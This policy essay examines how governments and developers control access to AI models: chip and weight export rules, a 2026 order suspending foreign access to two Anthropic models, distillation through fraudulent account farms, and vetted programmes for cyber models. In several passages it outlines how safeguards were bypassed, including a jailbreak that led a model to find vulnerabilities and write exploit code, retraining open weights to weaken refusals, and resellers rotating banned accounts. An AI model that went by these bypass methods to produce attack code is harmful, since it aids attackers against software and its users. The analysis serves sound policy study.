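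Another objection is that BIS is applying a new interpretation of its rule to past exports. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says that this always covered a data centre that devotes more than half of its computing power to such a company, and that companies in breach should report themselves. Many had thought the rule applied only to the buyer or recipient of the chips, and BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing gave them reason to think so. A court may be reluctant to let BIS punish companies for having read the rule that way.

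Under a narrower reading of the law, BIS would still control the sale of new chips but would have little authority over those already abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, or a similar law, would settle the question of authority but would not provide officers to check what the data centres report.

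## Controlling access to AI models

Someone who cannot buy advanced chips can still use an AI model that runs on someone else's chips. A government can limit who uses a model by controlling its weights, hosted access to it, or the computing power needed to run it. With hosted access, the model stays on the computers of its developer or a cloud provider, and users send requests over the internet.

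| What the government controls | Gatekeeper | Whom the gatekeeper has to check | Can it withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Staff and cloud companies that store the model | No, once an outsider has a copy |
| Hosted access | Developer and cloud platforms | Every user, possibly hundreds of millions | Yes, within hours |
| Computing power | Cloud providers and data centres | Customers who rent chips | Yes for rented chips, no for chips the user owns |

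Weights are the cheapest to monitor because few people handle them. A developer can check a few hundred employees thoroughly, and it doesn't need many more employees when the number of users grows tenfold. But a single theft defeats the control, because the thief can copy the file without limit.

Hosted access involves far more people, but the developer sees their requests and can cut them off. Controlling computing power does little to stop people from running a finished model. If a model needs eight H100s, for example, Chinese companies could run 94 copies in a single foreign data centre without exceeding the limit in the new remote-access rule.

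### Why publishing the weights ends the developer's control

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the developer no longer receives users' requests, so it can't refuse them, ban anyone or count its users. The classifiers that screen requests are separate programs on the developer's servers, and users can run the model without them. A developer can also train the model itself to refuse some requests, but people who have the weights can train it further and weaken those refusals.

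The developer of an open-weight model also can't correct mistakes in copies people have already downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it. If someone finds a way around the safeguards of a hosted model, the developer can fix them for all users at once.

An authority can still put duties on websites that distribute open-weight models and on cloud providers that run them. These duties make the models less convenient to use, but they don't stop people who already have a copy and suitable chips. A licence that forbids harmful uses doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to find each violator, and the cost of doing so grows with the number of users.

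Open-weight models also limit what a government can achieve by controlling closed ones. Refusing someone access to a closed model prevents harm only until an open-weight model has the same capabilities, which takes months.

### The 2025 export rule on model weights

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) announced the first American export rule on model weights. Companies would need a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to many countries. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, a new closed model would have needed a licence for only about that long.

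According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS would normally have refused the licence. Companies based in the United States or one of 18 partners, such as Japan and Germany, could send the weights without one unless the destination was under an American arms embargo.

The rule would probably have been cheap to enforce, since only about a dozen developers had trained models even a tenth as large. But on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its officers not to enforce it. Holland & Knight explains that the remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 formally removed the control on weights. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reports that BIS acknowledges in that rule that the 2025 framework "has never been enforced". The framework therefore provides no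 evidence of how well such a control would work.

### The order to bar foreigners from two models

The Commerce Department used export controls against hosted access for 18 days in June 2026. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, especially against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that look for security flaws in important software.

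The next day, a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated Fable 5's safeguards, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amazon researchers had also found a way around them. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of Amazon's report.

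On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. National Law Review calls the order the first known American use of export controls to restrict a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

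Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that a minor flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that developers could release hardly any new models if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process for doing so.

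On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to find and fix security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity and to help write standards for later models.

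The two sides' accounts are hard to compare because Anthropic has published much more. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, barring people from Fable 5 did little to keep this capability from attackers. But Anthropic was testing a claim against its own product, and Lutnick and the unnamed official did not set out the government's evidence in their statements.

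The government could reply that it had to act before it knew how serious the jailbreak was. Hosted access makes such caution possible because a developer can restore the service later. If the jailbreak had opened up all of the model's cyber capabilities, waiting two weeks to collect evidence might have done much more damage than a two-week shutdown. This is a good argument for a short suspension under clear rules, but a weaker one for a suspension that depended on users' nationality.

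### Rules that depend on facts the gatekeeper does not have

Anthropic shut off American users as well because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A developer may know a user's email address, payment card and network location, but these do not establish nationality. A developer relying on them could mistake a German engineer in Texas with an American card for an American, or an American student in Berlin for a foreigner.

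Business customers make the problem harder because many of them connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API), so the developer sees requests from one company but not the people behind them. National Law Review points out that foreign employees could reach a restricted model through a sales platform or a coding tool. Anthropic would have had to ask its customers to check their staff, and some of those customers would have had to ask their own customers to do the same.

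If a developer had 100 million users and software could check a passport for $1, checking every user would cost $100 million. If 2% of the checks were inconclusive and a person needed five minutes to review each one, the reviews would take about 1,000 people a month. If half of all users were foreign and the checks wrongly passed one foreigner in 1,000, 50,000 people would still have access in breach of the order. Anthropic could comply immediately only by shutting down access completely, so it had the same reason to overcomply as a bank that closes every account linked to a risky region.

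The order was also a poor match for the danger. It barred Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including people working on the safeguards, and foreign companies that wanted to fix their own software. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly as written, an American criminal could have kept access.

A government can avoid much of this by basing a rule on facts the gatekeeper already holds. When the government partly restored access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, it approved a set of organisations. A developer with a small number of vetted partners can easily apply such a list. If a rule requires a new fact about every user, the gatekeeper needs time to collect it, and the government could meanwhile restrict the few functions that worry it most.

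Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by restricting what the model does for all users. The company trained a classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. But the classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

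Both sides also lacked an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak by four questions:

- How much can the user do that existing tools, including weaker models, cannot?
- For how many different kinds of attack does the jailbreak work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
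- How easily can someone find out about it?

If Anthropic's tests are correct, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question. But a developer has an interest in giving low scores to jailbreaks of its own model, so a shared scale would be more convincing if a government laboratory or another outsider applied it. Scoring jailbreaks costs about the same however many people use the model, while the cost of passport checks grows with each new user.

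### The accounts that Anthropic traced to three Chinese laboratories

The passport example assumes that users do not try to deceive the developer. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a method known as distillation. Developers often legitimately distill their own models into smaller versions, but Anthropic's terms prohibit customers from distilling Claude, and the company does not sell access in China.

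| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Abilities it was trying to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading of answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

These figures are Anthropic's own claim. The company says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from network addresses and other technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic's post includes no reply from any of the three laboratories and none of the records outsiders would need to check the claim. Anthropic also competes with the laboratories and uses the case to argue for export controls, which it has long supported.

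The more than 16 million exchanges average about 670 per account. Use probably varied widely between accounts, but the average suggests that many did not have to last long to be useful. Anthropic says the laboratories got access through commercial resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

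Most requests would have looked harmless individually, but there were patterns across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, allegedly shared payment methods and acted in coordination. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. A campaign can therefore keep adapting after the developer has discovered it.

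### When a ban deters re-entry

A ban deters a violator from coming back only if a new account costs more than it yields before the developer detects it. If an account yields v a day after usage fees, lasts D days and costs k to set up, re-entry pays as long as

v × D > k

Suppose each exchange is worth 3 cents to a laboratory after fees. An account with 670 exchanges then earns about $20. At 67 exchanges a day, it earns about $2 a day and must last ten days to reach that total. The table shows the operator's profit or loss on one account.

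| Cost of a new account | Detection after 10 days | Detection after 5 days | Detection after 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $19 profit | $9 profit | $3 profit |
| $5 | $15 profit | $5 profit | $1 loss |
| $30 | $10 loss | $20 loss | $26 loss |

An operator with 24,000 accounts that cost $5 each and last ten days makes $360,000. Banning the accounts one at a time does not help much. If a staff member spends $10 worth of time on each case, the developer pays twice as much to close an account as the operator pays to replace it, an even worse ratio than in the example of shell companies that evade sanctions.

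The developer does better when it finds a whole group of accounts. If an investigation costs $5,000 and closes 2,000 linked accounts, each closure costs $2.50 and the operator has to spend $10,000 on replacements. The saving depends on closing the accounts together, because an operator that loses a few first may learn how they were detected and change the rest.

Raising the cost of an account is more reliable, but honest customers pay too. If a developer has 10 million customers and an identity check costs $2, checking them all costs $20 million. A refundable deposit of $30 would deter the operator in the example at every detection speed in the table. An honest customer would lose only the interest, about $1.50 a year at 5%, though some people could not spare the $30.

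The developer can also let people use the model without an identity check but limit their use. Suppose unverified accounts may make only 20 exchanges a day. An account then yields 60 cents a day, or $6 in ten days, which leaves a profit of $1. The operator would need 80,000 accounts for 16 million exchanges, and its total profit would fall from $360,000 to $80,000. If the developer cut the detection time to eight days, the operator would lose money. If only 2% of honest customers needed more than 20 exchanges a day, the identity checks would cost $400,000 instead of $20 million. However, less active accounts may be harder to detect, so D could rise when v falls.

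The calculation depends on how much the violator values each exchange. A laboratory that saves months of research may value each one at far more than 3 cents. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon may need only a few answers, so the account is worth having however quickly the developer can realistically detect the misuse. For harms of that kind, the developer has to refuse the request, because banning the account afterward is too late.

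### Four ways of deciding who gets in

By late 2026, American developers were combining several of these methods.

| Design | What the developer checks | How a violator may get through |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership bar | Who owns the customer | An unrelated company acts for the barred one |
| Identity check | Who opened the account | The verified person passes on access |
| Vetted access | The organisation, its purpose and its security | An approved organisation misuses the model or loses a password |
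| Shared indicators | Whether another company has seen the same violator | The violator changes what the companies recognise |

Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers includes their subsidiaries in other countries. As under the ownership rule in sanctions, Anthropic does not have to name every subsidiary. The ban keeps out firms that sign contracts in their own name, as most large businesses do because they need proper invoices and support. It does little against a reseller that no Chinese company owns. It also does not apply to individual users, who have no corporate owner.

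Anthropic checks some users more closely than others. After finding the fraudulent accounts, it tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people had exploited most often to set up such accounts. This costs less than checking everyone, but people running fraudulent accounts can switch to another kind of account, and Anthropic then has to tighten verification for that kind too.

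Sharing indicators, such as technical traces of a known operator, makes one company's discovery useful to the others. Suppose an operator can use each of five developers' models for ten days before being caught. If it uses the same identities with each developer in turn, it gets 50 days of access when the developers don't share indicators, but only ten when the first to detect it immediately warns the others. Sharing also forces it to replace its identities five times as often, which raises k for each day of use.

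Anthropic says it shares such indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. If one developer wrongly flags a researcher, however, that researcher could lose access to every major model, so developers should probably investigate shared warnings before banning anyone. Sharing indicators also doesn't help control open-weight models, because their users have no accounts to close.

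### Vetted access to the strongest cyber models

Cybersecurity is the main field in which developers vet users before giving them access, because the same request can help a defender or an attacker. A water company looking for flaws in its control software asks much the same questions as a saboteur. The developer therefore needs to know who is asking and whether they have permission to test the system.

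Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced roughly 150 more on 2 June. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026), these organisations had to meet security requirements before using Mythos. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Mythos, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes access to version 5.1 as still limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

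OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has grown larger. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports that it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by early September. The number of separate organisations may be lower if some have more than one workspace. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's general models for ordinary defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks, such as simulated attacks on a client's systems.

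| Programme | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | about 50 in April 2026, about 200 after the June expansion | not given in the announcements |
| Daybreak | 2,000 organisations and workspaces by early September 2026 | not given in the announcements |

Without the number of refusals, outsiders can't tell how strict the vetting is. OpenAI might have admitted 2,000 of 2,100 applicants or 2,000 of 20,000. Even a high refusal rate would not prove that OpenAI refused the right applicants. An authority could find out more by sending undercover applicants, as researchers did with the firms that sell shell companies.

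The cost of vetting grows roughly in proportion to the number of organisations. If checking one costs $5,000, checking 200 costs $1 million and checking 50,000 would cost $250 million. OpenAI has found a way to reduce this cost by giving access to partners that use its cyber models on behalf of their customers, rather than to the customers themselves. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) names 16 such partners, including Accenture, IBM and Cisco, and lists identity checks, logging and human oversight among the possible safeguards. If each partner served 500 customers, OpenAI would vet 16 companies instead of 8,000.

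The partners thus become a second layer of gatekeepers. They know their customers' systems better than OpenAI does, so they may more easily notice when someone asks them to test a system that belongs to somebody else. But OpenAI depends on them to judge whether each engagement is legitimate, and they earn money from each one. OpenAI could repeat a random sample of their checks, as technicians did with the pollution readings in Gujarat.

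Strict vetting also slows defenders. Anthropic says Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a European review that used several companies' models to examine 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95%. An organisation that waits months for approval may leave such flaws open, though once they are found, someone still has to write and install the repairs.

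OpenAI has offered $1 billion in credit to American utilities, local governments, small banks and others that cannot afford large security teams. These organisations may need the help most, but some, such as small water companies, may also be the least able to protect their logins. Someone who steals a login gets past the vetting without having to deceive OpenAI. As the programme expands, it has to rely more on monitoring what its members do.

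Governments have also begun to ask for vetted access. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Such a limit is much easier to apply than one based on nationality, because the developer starts with an empty list and adds the organisations it has checked. But everyone else, including most honest users, has to wait.

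All of these programmes will be effective only for a limited time. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If one of them publishes its weights, vetting will no longer keep those capabilities from attackers. Until then, the programmes give defenders time to repair their software, which helps even if attackers eventually get an equally capable model.

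### Where models differ from money and chips

Experience with sanctions suggests that developers should not rely on names to keep users out. An evader can replace an AI account for a few dollars, while a new shell company may cost thousands and needs a bank account before it can do business. Developers should therefore expect more trouble with re-entry than OFAC has. Restrictions could also push users toward open-weight models, much as sanctions led to Russia's shadow fleet. Once users have paid for the chips and staff to run these models, they may not return to a closed one when its developer relaxes its rules.

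Other lessons from chips do not apply to software. If smugglers take 1% of the world's chips, they get about 1% of its computing power, and the authority can at least try to count the missing chips. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, and because the original stays in place, nothing is missing to reveal the theft. Controls on weights therefore have to work almost perfectly, whereas controls on chips can still be useful when some chips are smuggled.

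AI models also have too many users for some of the checks that work for chips. In the earlier example, data centres spent $500 on each corporate customer. A developer with 200 million users would have to spend $100 billion to do the same. A check on every user therefore has to cost cents per person, and developers can afford thorough identity checks only for a small group, such as people who use the model heavily or want its most dangerous functions.

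Developers have one large advantage over banks and chip makers, because whoever hosts an AI model can have software examine every request and answer at little cost. A rule can therefore forbid a kind of use, such as writing code for an attack, without requiring users to prove their identity.

This advantage is smallest where harmful and legitimate requests look alike. In cybersecurity, the developer needs to know whether the user has permission to test a system, and in distillation it needs to know what happens to the answers. The developer may be unable to determine either, even from the full conversation.
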